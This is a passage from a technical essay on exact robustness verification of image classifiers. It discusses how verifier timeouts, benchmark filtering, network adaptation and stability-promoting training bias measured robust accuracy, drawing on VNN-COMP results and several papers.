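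Results at other radii can resolve some timeouts. An adversarial example at one radius is also valid at every larger radius, and a proof of robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller one. For example, if the solver finds an adversarial example for an image at radius 0.1, the image is also not robust at 0.2, even if the solver timed out there.

### Changing verifiability without changing robustness

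Robustness does not determine how hard a network is to verify. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) presents ReluSplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. Li and Nguyen built it to generate difficult test problems for verifiers.

ReluSplitter relies on the fact that t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) for every number t. It starts with a stable unit that is always on, whose weighted sum z stays between two positive limits. It picks a number τ between those limits and replaces the unit with two new ones, ReLU(z − τ) and ReLU(τ − z). A unit in an added layer then puts the original value back together:

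ReLU(ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z) + τ) = ReLU(z)

Both new units are unstable, because z can fall on either side of τ.

In Li and Nguyen's example, a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Its weighted sum is between 3 and 7, so it is always on. With τ = 4.5, the first new unit has the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, and the second has the same sum with its sign reversed. The change increases the number of unstable units in the network from two to four, so the largest possible number of cases rises from 4 to 16.

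Li and Nguyen tested ReluSplitter on 41 MNIST problems that four leading verifiers could all solve within 120 seconds, and allowed 360 seconds for the rewritten versions. On average, α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list as the winner of the 2026 competition, took about 12.6 times as long on the rewritten versions, and the other three took between 6.4 and 7.5 times as long. A few problems account for much of the increase. The median increase for α,β-CROWN was only 10%, but one problem took about 150 times as long.

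The rewritten networks are also larger, which could have slowed the verifiers down. To check this, Li and Nguyen enlarged the same networks in the same way without adding unstable units. The average time changed by −23% to +58%, depending on the verifier, so instability caused most of the slowdown.

On the 41 rewritten problems, NeuralSAT had no timeouts, nnenum had one, α,β-CROWN had three and Marabou had 13. Some rewritten CIFAR-10 problems were much harder. Li and Nguyen selected 55 that had timed out and allowed 20 minutes for each, but only seven could be solved, although the original version of each had taken less than two minutes.

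A researcher who used Marabou would therefore lose 13 of the 41 MNIST results after the rewriting, even though every network is as robust as before. Rewriting can also make verification slightly faster. The 23% decrease came from Marabou, which was faster on the enlarged control networks than on the originals. If someone could rewrite a hard network as an equivalent easy one, an exact result for the easy version would also hold for the original.

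ReluSplitter's changes are artificial, and a verifier could probably be designed to recognise and undo them. The experiment shows that robustness and verifiability can vary separately, but it gives little evidence about how closely they are related in networks that developers train in practice.

### How robustness and verifiability are related in trained networks

Evidence from trained networks is mixed on whether more robust networks are easier to verify. Adversarial training more than doubled the number of searches that finished on the tiny network of Carlini and colleagues. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* that adversarial training usually makes networks more robust without making them easier to verify. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks whose weights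 and unit outputs take only two values. At a given test radius, verification was faster for networks trained with a larger radius, which were also more robust. The covariance between robustness and solvability may therefore not have the same sign for every kind of training.

The pattern is clearer for individual images. When an image has many adversarial examples well inside the permitted radius, an attack usually finds one in moments. If the nearest adversarial example is far outside the radius, a quick bound may be enough to prove robustness. The hard images are mostly those in between, where the verifier has to search many cases to tell whether the nearest adversarial example is inside the radius.

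*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) found this pattern with a network that outputs the digits in a picture as a sequence. The paper tested whether an attacker could make the sequence too long, and gave the verifier 30 minutes per image. The verifier could prove that no attack was possible at small radii, and attacks succeeded at large ones, but a large share of images remained undecided. Bosman and colleagues also found that timeouts were especially common where the answer changed from robust to not robust.

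With this pattern, the bias can go either way. Suppose a verifier settles every fragile image and every clearly robust one, but only a quarter of the borderline images. Suppose also that half of the borderline images are robust, both among those it settles and among those it doesn't.

| Fragile | Borderline | Clearly robust | True robust accuracy | Robust share of settled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
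| 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

Measuring only the settled images makes a fairly robust network look too robust and a fairly fragile one look too fragile. The networks in the top and bottom rows appear to differ by 29 points, but the true difference is 20. Certified accuracy counts every undecided image as a failure, which gives 45% and 25% for these two networks. Both figures are too low, but their difference is correct because the networks have the same number of undecided images and the same share of those images is robust.

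The choice of verifier also affects the bias. Leading verifiers run attacks early, so they settle fragile images quickly. The solver that Bosman and colleagues used has no built-in attack, which they suggest is why it timed out on so many tests that should have produced adversarial examples. The tests it did decide therefore make the networks look too robust. A verifier that found adversarial examples easily but often failed to prove robustness would make the same networks look too fragile.

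Bosman and colleagues reused work from tests the solver had already completed, and this alone settled 300 of 474 cases that had previously timed out. V therefore depends on the verifier, the computer and the time limit as well as the network.

Measuring the bias directly would require the right answers for the problems that time out. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, point out that nobody knows the right answer when no verifier can finish a proof and no attack succeeds. They build networks with hidden adversarial examples instead, and *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes a way to construct problems known in advance to be robust. Both kinds of problem are useful for finding errors in verifiers, but they cannot show how many of the timeouts on an ordinary network are robust, because their designers chose the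 answers.

### Selecting networks and changing them

In the examples so far, the networks were left as their developers made them, and the verifier failed to solve some of them. Reweighting can sometimes correct the resulting bias. Suppose that the ten networks in the first example consist of five shallow ones, with an average robust accuracy of 54%, and five deep ones, with an average of 78%. The verifier solves three shallow networks and one deep one, and the solved networks in each group have the same average as the whole group. The unweighted average of the four results is 60%. Since half of the ten networks are deep, a researcher can give the shallow and deep averages equal weight, which yields (54 + 78) / 2 = 66%, the correct average for all ten.

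This works only if solved and unsolved networks of the same depth are equally robust on average. It also needs at least one solved network of each depth, because no choice of weights can make up for a depth that has none. In this example, the verifier solved only one deep network, so that network has to represent all five.

Training or pruning a network so that a verifier can solve it is different, because this intervention may alter the robustness researchers want to measure. Liu and colleagues, for example, add a term to the training loss that rewards units for staying on or off when the input changes slightly. They want the networks to be both easier to verify and more robust, so the change in robustness is partly deliberate. Xiao and colleagues also intervene, by penalizing large weights during training and then pruning.

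Let R₀ be a network's robust accuracy after ordinary training and R₁ its robust accuracy after the change. The total error then has two parts:

E[R₁ | V = 1] − E[R₀] = (E[R₁ | V = 1] − E[R₁]) + (E[R₁] − E[R₀])

The first bracketed term is the selection bias for the altered networks, and the second is the average effect of the alteration. Suppose a researcher alters the six unsolved networks until the verifier can finish on all of them, which raises their average robust accuracy from 70% to 74%. All ten networks are now solvable, so the selection bias is zero. But the measured average is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 74 = 68.4%, which is 2.4 points above the original networks' average of 66%. Reweighting cannot remove this error, because the sample no longer contains the six original networks.

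The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors cannot observe how a patient given one treatment would have responded to another. Manski applies the same bounds to these unobserved outcomes as to missing data. Unlike doctors, neural network researchers can keep the original network and test both versions. If the altered network's exact robust accuracy lies outside the range between the original's certified accuracy and its attack accuracy, the alteration must have changed the network's robustness. If it lies inside that range, the alteration may still have changed robustness, but by no more than the distance from the exact value to the further end of the range.

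### Which conclusions need a representative sample

Social scientists say that a finding has internal validity if it is credible for the cases studied, and external validity if it also holds for the population of interest. Exact verification provides excellent internal validity. Manski criticises researchers who treat external validity as secondary and settle for effects they can estimate only in an unrepresentative group. The 4.2-fold increase in distance that Carlini and colleagues reported is such an effect because it covers only cases in which the search finished on both networks.

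How much this matters depends on the conclusion:

| Type of conclusion | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a universal claim | PGD does not always find an adversarial example when one exists | One network, of any kind |
| Statement about one network | This network's robust accuracy is 51.02% | That network, unaltered |
| Average | PGD overstates robustness by three points on average | Solved networks that match the rest on average, or bounds |
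| Ranking | One defence is better than another | The same order among the unsolved networks |
| Trend | Larger networks are more robust | Solved networks that match the rest at every size |

Selection bias cannot invalidate a counterexample. If someone claims that PGD finds every adversarial example, a single image on which it fails disproves the claim, however unusual the network. But no number of successes on solvable networks can prove that a defence always helps, because the failures may all be among the unsolved ones.

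A bias that affects two defences equally doesn't change their ranking. If both measured averages are six points too low, the difference between them is still correct. But a defence can itself make networks easier or harder to verify, and then the two averages come from different kinds of networks. Bounds can still establish which defence is better if the lowest possible value for one is above the highest possible value for the other.

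A measured trend can be wrong even within the range of sizes that a verifier can handle. Suppose that size has no effect on robustness, and that half of the networks at each size have a robust accuracy of 50% and half have 70%. If the verifier solves every small network but only the more robust large ones, the measured average rises from 60% for small networks to 70% for large ones. If it solved networks without regard to their robustness, the measured trend would be correct for those sizes. Extending that trend to networks ten or a hundred times larger would still require a reason to think it continues, and Manski calls extrapolation from untenable assumptions "wishful".

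## Which networks and images do today's verifiers handle?

Verifiers now finish on much larger networks than they could in 2017, but researchers built or trained many of those networks with verification in mind. The most complete record of what verifiers can do is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), whose organisers run every tool on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. The 2026 edition, described by Ladner and colleagues, had 13 tools and 3,618 test cases on 553 networks. Each test case consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually robustness on one image.

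Many of the test cases do not involve images. The largest set has 1,080 cases for sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The table below covers nine sets, with 1,075 cases in total, that test image classifiers or an object detector against changes to pixels. The solved shares are those of α,β-CROWN, which won in both years. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

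| Image set | Networks | Parameters | Input values | Cases in 2026 | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Proved robust / adversarial example found (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% | 18 / 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 100 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 93 / 6 |
| YOLO (object detector) | 1 | – | 8,112 | 72 | 84.7% | 91.7% | 66 / 0 |
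| TinyImageNet | 1 | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 139 / 38 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 9 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 25 / 127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% | 127 / 33 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 95.6% | 80.0% | 0 / 36 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 6 | – | 3,072 or more | 60 | new in 2026 | 63.3% | 27 / 11 |
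| Vision transformers | 2 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 123 / 0 |

Verifiers still struggle with images. In the competition's regular track, which holds the sets that at least half of the participants voted for, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. Of the 209 cases it failed to solve, 206 belong to these nine sets, where it solved 81%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 77% of the same cases, and PyRAT, which came third, solved 59%.

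A verifier solves a case by either proving robustness or finding an adversarial example, so a high share of solved cases does not mean that the networks are robust. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the cases, all by finding adversarial examples.

The test cases changed between the two years, which makes the results in the table harder to compare. On VGG16, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 cases both times, but one of them was an adversarial example in 2025 and none was in 2026. With 200 CIFAR-100 cases a year, the rise from 64.5% to 80.0% is too large to be plausibly due to sampling, so the verifier probably improved there. The one-point changes on TinyImageNet and the vision transformers could easily be chance. The fall on the traffic signs is also weak evidence that the verifier got worse, since those 45 cases come from only nine images, each tested at five radii. Both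 competition reports list test sets designed to track progress from year to year as an idea for the future.

Some of the reported solved shares are also doubtful. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, compared with 61.5% for the next best tool. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the rules accept a proof unless another tool produces a valid adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues point out that the designers of this set had removed most images with adversarial examples, so it may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT received penalties for ten answers on other sets. Its 200 vision-transformer answers could all be correct even if some of the proofs are not, because a strong attack had already failed on those images.

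In 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 cases as robust. When the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking adversarial examples, 19 of those answers counted as wrong. NNV's developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that one of the tool's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### How designers adapt the networks

A network may have to change a lot before a verifier can handle it, as the vision transformers show. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and three attention heads, which let one region of an image influence how the network processes another. One transformer divides each CIFAR-10 image into only four patches. The transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, making them by far the smallest networks in the table for which the report gives a size, and they also have the lowest solved share.

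The designers also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Both rescale the values inside a network. Layer normalisation uses the average and spread of the values for the current image, so a perturbation changes the rescaling, and a verifier has to bound the result of dividing by a varying quantity. Batch normalisation uses an average and spread that stay fixed after training, so it is linear and easy to verify.

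The two resulting transformers classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide network reached 87.3%, even though its training radius of 8/255 was at least four times that of either transformer. The competition tests the transformers at a radius of 1/255. A proof about one of them shows that verifiers can handle attention, but it is poor evidence of how robust an accurate transformer would be.

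The object detector's designers started from YOLOv2, a widely used network that finds and labels objects in images. They replaced its backbone, which extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. They trained the detector adversarially with an ℓ1 penalty, which can make a network easier to verify. They also chose a lenient property to verify. The detector outputs 845 candidate boxes, five for each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, and passes if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence, even if other boxes report objects that are not there. That property is reasonable for a first test of detectors, but the 91.7% solved share is not comparable with a share for classifiers, which must keep one label ahead of all the others.

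The CIFAR-100 networks have a much more ordinary design. They are residual networks, in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers, and the larger one is almost identical to the standard ResNet-18. However, their designers trained them with CROWN, a fast incomplete method that bounds each unit between linear functions of the input. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts from CROWN's bounds, so the training tightened the same kind of bound that the verifier computes. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has nearly the same layers but could have far more unstable ReLUs, so this result doesn't show that verifiers can handle ResNet-18 in general.

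Some sets have not been adapted in this way. The nine CORA networks all have seven hidden layers of 250 units. For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, their developers trained one network normally, one with interval bounds and one with a related method. The traffic-sign networks restrict many of their weights to two values to save memory and energy, and two of them classify over 95% of German traffic signs correctly. In both sets, however, most solved cases are adversarial examples. In CORA, α,β-CROWN found 127 adversarial examples and proved only 25 images robust.

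The MetaRoom set has the opposite pattern, with 93 proofs and six adversarial examples, but its perturbations are tiny. They cover the image changes caused by moving a camera about a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

### Does VGG16 show that size no longer matters?

The competition used VGG16, a well-known classifier for ImageNet photographs, at its full size of 138 million parameters, roughly 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers have. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 case but only 61.5% of the transformer cases, which might suggest that network size no longer matters.

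The perturbations mostly explain this. The 18 cases range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and their designer, Stanley Bak, picked the pixels at random. When only one pixel can change, almost every unit near the input keeps a fixed value. Each unit in VGG16's first layer takes its input from a three-by-three square of pixels, so one pixel can influence at most nine of that layer's 50,176 positions. The affected area grows from layer to layer, but the changes start from only three numbers, the pixel's red, green and blue values. Most of the verifier's computation is spent on units that can switch state, and a one-pixel perturbation may leave very few of them.

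At any given radius, verification is much harder when all the pixels can change, but a small enough radius can make even that easy, because each unit's input changes too little to switch the unit on or off. The description of the set gives the number of pixels that can change but no radius. The results therefore do not show whether a verifier could determine if a network is robust on typical ImageNet images at a radius that researchers would consider a meaningful test.

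Eighteen cases are also too few and too varied to estimate the robust accuracy of VGG16. An average over them would mix one-pixel and whole-image perturbations in proportions that reflect only the design of the set. The results do show that the software can load a network of this size and compute useful bounds within 20 minutes per case. That was far out of reach for the verifiers of 2017, so memory and the number of weights are no longer always the main obstacle.

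### How designers choose the images

For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that CROWN alone could prove robust. They limited images with known adversarial examples to about 18% of the CIFAR-100 set, and included those to catch verifiers that wrongly report them as robust. For the vision transformers, they excluded every image that PGD could break in 1,000 attempts from different starting points.

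The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, show the effect of the first filter. SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then computes bounds with CROWN and an improved version of it, and stops if neither settles the case. On CIFAR-100, it found 33 adversarial examples, as many as any other tool, but proved no image robust. On a set of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150 cases.

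After this kind of filtering, the share of instances a verifier solves no longer indicates a network's robust accuracy. Suppose two networks each classify the same 1,000 test images, and a competition's designers keep only the images that neither an attack nor a quick bound can settle. The numbers below are invented.

| Out of 1,000 test images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 400 | 250 |
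| Broken by the attack | 230 | 130 |
| Proved robust by the quick bound | 250 | 500 |
| Left for the competition | 120 | 120 |
| Of these, proved robust by a complete verifier | 96 | 48 |
| **Solved share in the competition** | **80%** | **40%** |
| Certified accuracy on all 1,000 images | 34.6% | 54.8% |
| Highest possible true robust accuracy | 37.0% | 62.0% |

Network A has twice the solved share but is much less robust. The competition result depends only on the 120 borderline images, and most of the difference between the networks lies in the other 880. To recover the robust accuracy, a reader would need to know how many images the designers discarded at each step.

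On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the 200 filtered cases robust and found adversarial examples for 33, so the robust share of this set lies between 63.5% and 83.5%. The true robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-100 test set could be above or below this range.

Some sets favor difficult cases even more directly. In the Challenging Certified Training set, 30% of the cases had already timed out, compared with 5% of the tests on its six networks.

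Outside competitions, researchers often save time by verifying only the first 100 or 1,000 test images. Xiao and colleagues, for example, spent up to an hour per image on the first 100 MNIST digits. This is much less harmful than filtering by difficulty, provided that the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty. The main drawback is then lower precision. If half of all test images are robust, an estimate from a random sample of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and a sample of 1,000 reduces this to about three. Many differences between training methods are smaller than ten points, although testing the methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise.

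The order of the test images does matter for MNIST. Its creators, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, noted when they released the dataset that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Accuracies measured on the first 100 or 1,000 images are therefore probably a little too high. A random sample of the same size would avoid this problem and take no more computing time.

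### Why a competition needs unrepresentative problems

These choices suit the competition's purpose, which Ladner and colleagues define as an objective comparison of the scalability and speed of verification methods. Images that every tool settles in a second, or that no tool will ever settle, cannot separate good tools from poor ones. SuperSimple's developer, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to identify sets that have become too easy, because a set that such a simple method solves almost entirely is of little use for measuring further progress. Li and Nguyen similarly proposed a set made with ReluSplitter because, they said, many existing problems are too easy or too hard to be useful for evaluating modern verifiers.

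The rules also cap the combined time limits of a set at six hours, and the organisers pay for the computers. At up to 100 seconds per image, running one tool on all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images could take more than 11 days for each network. Dropping the images that a quick bound can settle leaves more of the six hours for informative cases.

The adapted networks have a similar justification. A set built from full-sized transformers would probably have produced only timeouts, which would have taught developers nothing about handling attention. The designers of the transformer set say they made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. The competition report calls some of its problems real-world ones, but it doesn't claim to sample deployed networks. The error arises when others cite the share of problems solved as evidence that verification works on transformers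 or ResNets in general.

A more serious worry is that the choice of problems may favour some tools over others. Participants propose many of the sets, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the nine in the table: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, YOLO and the vision transformers. It trained the CIFAR-100 networks with its own kind of bound, which may favour verifiers that use the same bounds. Developers also choose their tools' settings to suit the competition's problems. The other teams' votes give some protection against an unfair set, but they do not make the problems neutral.

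### How much the results depend on the benchmark

In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested eight complete verifiers with their default settings, without tuning them for the problem. König criticises the common practice of testing a new verifier on a few networks, often created solely for that purpose, and instead collected 79 networks from earlier publications, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The verifiers ran on 100 sampled images per network, with up to an hour per image. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics-processor time.

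No verifier was best everywhere. The table shows how many of 2,500 cases each verifier solved for ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, which is about 3/255.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics processor | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | Graphics processor | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | Graphics processor | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | Ordinary processor | 1,799 | 841 |
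| nnenum | Ordinary processor | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | Ordinary processor | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | Ordinary processor | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | Ordinary processor | 358 | 307 |

BaDNB was the weakest of the three GPU tools on MNIST and the strongest on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used α,β-CROWN would have had exact results for more MNIST cases than one who used BaDNB, but for fewer CIFAR-10 cases. The five CPU tools had no solved CIFAR-10 case in common.

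The type of layer mattered just as much. On MNIST networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of ReLU, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 cases and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497. The ranking also changed with the perturbation radius. On MNIST, Marabou was far behind most other CPU-based tools at small radii but competitive at large ones.

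Many of the failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the proof. On CIFAR-10, the CPU-based tools stopped mostly because of unsupported network structures or unexplained errors rather than timeouts. Most of the MNIST cases that Neurify failed to solve involved networks with three-dimensional input arrays, and Neurify accepts only two or four dimensions. A network can therefore be missing from a set of exact results because of a file format. This kind of selection is probably less harmful than selection by difficulty, since the number of array dimensions is unlikely to affect robustness much. Missing support for a type of layer is worse because it can remove an entire family of architectures from the evidence.

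On the ReLU networks, 94% of the MNIST cases that the graphics-processor tools solved were proofs of robustness, compared with 4% of the solved CIFAR-10 cases. Some of the other solved CIFAR-10 cases may be images that the networks misclassify even without perturbation. In the 2026 competition, 79% of α,β-CROWN's solved cases on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, were proofs. Certified training and the removal of most breakable images probably explain much of the difference from CIFAR-10.

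König's collection is closer to ordinary practice in its training methods than the competition's image sets are. Of its 79 networks, the thesis lists 38 with standard training, 26 with adversarial training and only 15 with certified training. Verifiers can thus produce many exact results for networks that nobody trained to be verifiable. But all 79 come from publications about verification, and König calls the collection representative only of the networks on which researchers usually test verifiers. Many of the 79 are fully connected, with 50 to 500 units per layer, and are much smaller than the classifiers that researchers normally use for photographs.

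## How do sparsity and stable ReLUs change the network being measured?

Many of the networks that verifiers can finish checking have few non-zero weights or few unstable ReLUs, because their developers trained or pruned them that way. An exact robustness result for such a network is a good estimate for the original network only if these changes left its robustness about the same.

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues trained networks for exact verification and measured the effect of several changes one at a time. Their main network had the same 4,804-ReLU design that Tjeng and colleagues had verified on MNIST, with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units. They started with adversarial training, then removed weights and units, and then added a loss that makes ReLUs stable.

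### Removing weights and units

Like Tjeng and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues first applied ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. They made the penalty as strong as they could without reducing clean accuracy. After training, they set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. Reducing the number of non-zero weights makes the verifier's linear programs smaller.

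They then applied ReLU pruning to units that rarely switch. If a unit was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replaced its output with zero. If it was off for fewer than 10%, they removed its ReLU and let the weighted sum pass through unchanged. The verifier never has to split on either kind of unit.

The 10% rule changes the network's outputs. For example, pruning a unit that is on for 8% of images removes its contribution to the outputs for those images. By contrast, *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* describes a method that uses only units proved stable over a whole set of inputs, which leaves the function unchanged on that set. An exact result for the compressed network therefore also holds for the original, as long as the set includes every permitted perturbation.

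Sparsity can also affect robustness directly. If a linear network multiplies its inputs by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, changing every input by at most ε can change the output by at most

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

With weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 1 and a radius of 0.1, the largest possible change is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.2. Adversarial training has to keep this change small, and ℓ1 regularisation penalises the same sum of absolute weights. Xiao and colleagues found that adversarial training also made many layers of their nonlinear networks sparse. This may partly explain why Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network was so much easier to verify than their ordinary one.

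### The stability loss

Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on a unit's weighted sum over all permitted perturbations. For a stable unit, both have the same sign, so their product is positive. Xiao and colleagues therefore added this term to the training loss for each unit:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the term is low for stable units and high for unstable ones. The product of the signs of u and l would identify stable units exactly, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide training.

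| l | u | State of the unit | u·l | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Always on | 3 | −0.999 |
| −0.1 | 2 | Unstable, but nearly always on | −0.2 | −0.66 |
| −1 | 1 | Unstable | −1 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | Unstable, with a wide range | −9 | 1.00 |

Training can lower this loss by narrowing a unit's range or moving it to one side of zero. The loss changes fastest when u·l is near −1 and hardly at all when it is near −9, so it mostly affects units that are already fairly close to stable.

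A unit with a narrower range reacts less to perturbations, which may make the network more robust. Units that stay on or off make the network closer to linear around each image, which restricts the functions it can learn.

The limits come from interval arithmetic and are wider than necessary, so the loss also penalises some units that are already stable. In the last hidden layer of one MNIST network, simple intervals gave more than twice as many unstable units as the exact verifier. For their smaller networks, Xiao and colleagues used a tighter version that reduced the excess to 29%.

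### Results on MNIST

The table shows the effect of each change at a radius of 0.1. The lower end of each range is certified accuracy. The upper end is the attack accuracy or the share of images on which the verifier found no adversarial example, whichever is lower.

| Training, with each row adding a change | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy (PGD) | True robust accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image |
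|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19% to 95% | 1,518 |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% to 95.25% | 505 |
| Removal of small weights | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% to 94.93% | 503 |
| ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% to 94.45% | 278 |
| Stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% to 94.38% | 101 |

The first row covers only the first 100 test images, with an hour for each, while the other rows cover all 10,000, with 120 seconds for each.

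Certified accuracy rose by 75 percentage points, while attack accuracy never changed by more than 0.34 points. Nearly all of the increase probably came from easier proofs, not greater robustness. PGD overstated the last network's robust accuracy by about 0.8 points. If it overstated the original network's by a similar amount, the original's true robust accuracy was about 94%, though the verifier could prove only 19%.

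Removing small weights raised certified accuracy by seven points but barely changed the number of unstable ReLUs, so sparsity helps even when it does not stabilise them. Adding the stability loss then reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by 177 per image. This cut the maximum number of cases the solver must check by a factor of about 10^53, but solving time fell only by a factor of 13, from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds.

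A stronger stability loss had a larger effect. At the highest weight that Xiao and colleagues tested, the network had only 16% as many unstable ReLUs as the one trained without the loss, and the verifier ran 65 times faster. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point, which nearly doubled the share of unaltered digits that the network misclassified, from 1.06% to about 2.06%. Xiao and colleagues warn that too much weight on this loss can limit what the network can learn and lower its true robust accuracy.

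### Results on CIFAR-10

The stability loss lowered clean and attack accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, it reduced the number of unstable ReLUs per image from 666 to 54 and raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. But attack accuracy fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, and clean accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

The stability loss raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack, and these results do not show which network was more robust. Without the loss, the network's true robust accuracy was between 7.09% and 31.28%. With the loss, it was between 20.27% and 22.74%, a range entirely inside the first. The upper limit of 22.74% accounts for adversarial examples that the verifier found and PGD had missed. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in certified accuracy mainly to faster verification.

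A drop in robustness seems somewhat more likely than a gain. PGD overstated robust accuracy by 4.0 to 6.5 points on the network with the stability loss. The other network is more robust unless PGD overstated its robust accuracy by at least 8.5 points, which is possible because attacks can work better on some networks than on others.

The same problem occurs in all five settings that Xiao and colleagues tested. The table shows how adding the stability loss changed each result, in percentage points.

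| Data and radius | Unstable ReLUs removed | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Possible change in true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 64% | −0.26 | +0.01 | +2.75 | −0.12 to +2.80 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 45% | −0.30 | 0.00 | +3.34 | −0.92 to +3.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 37% | −0.42 | +0.41 | +2.69 | −3.15 to +3.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 35% | −3.52 | −1.66 | +0.40 | −4.30 to +2.26 |
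| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92% | −10.24 | −4.50 | +13.18 | −11.01 to +15.65 |

Certified accuracy rose every time, but every range in the last column includes zero. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the stability loss lowered true robust accuracy by at most 0.12 points. The comparison networks already had ℓ1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning, so these figures measure the effect of the stability loss alone. Xiao and colleagues also verified a network without any of these changes, but only for MNIST at 0.1.

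### Do the networks have spare capacity?

Xiao and colleagues suggest that their networks stayed accurate because most neural networks have more parameters than they need. Their results support this on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, even though the architecture was the same. Removing 64% of the unstable ReLUs lowered clean accuracy by 0.26 points on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, while removing only 35% lowered it by 3.52 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

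A larger, six-layer MNIST network also fits their explanation. The stability loss reduced the number of ReLUs labelled unstable by 82% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.09 points. Spare capacity thus seems to depend on the task as well as the network. The finding that developers can make a network verifiable with almost no loss of accuracy may result from testing on easy data.

Pruning experiments on simulated robots also show large differences between tasks. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning a control policy can only improve a certified bound on its robustness, but the controller can still become much worse. In tests, a running robot (halfcheetah) kept its performance until about 70% of the weights were removed, whereas the gains for a hopping robot stopped at around 40%. For a walking robot, measured robustness rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%.

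### Binarized networks

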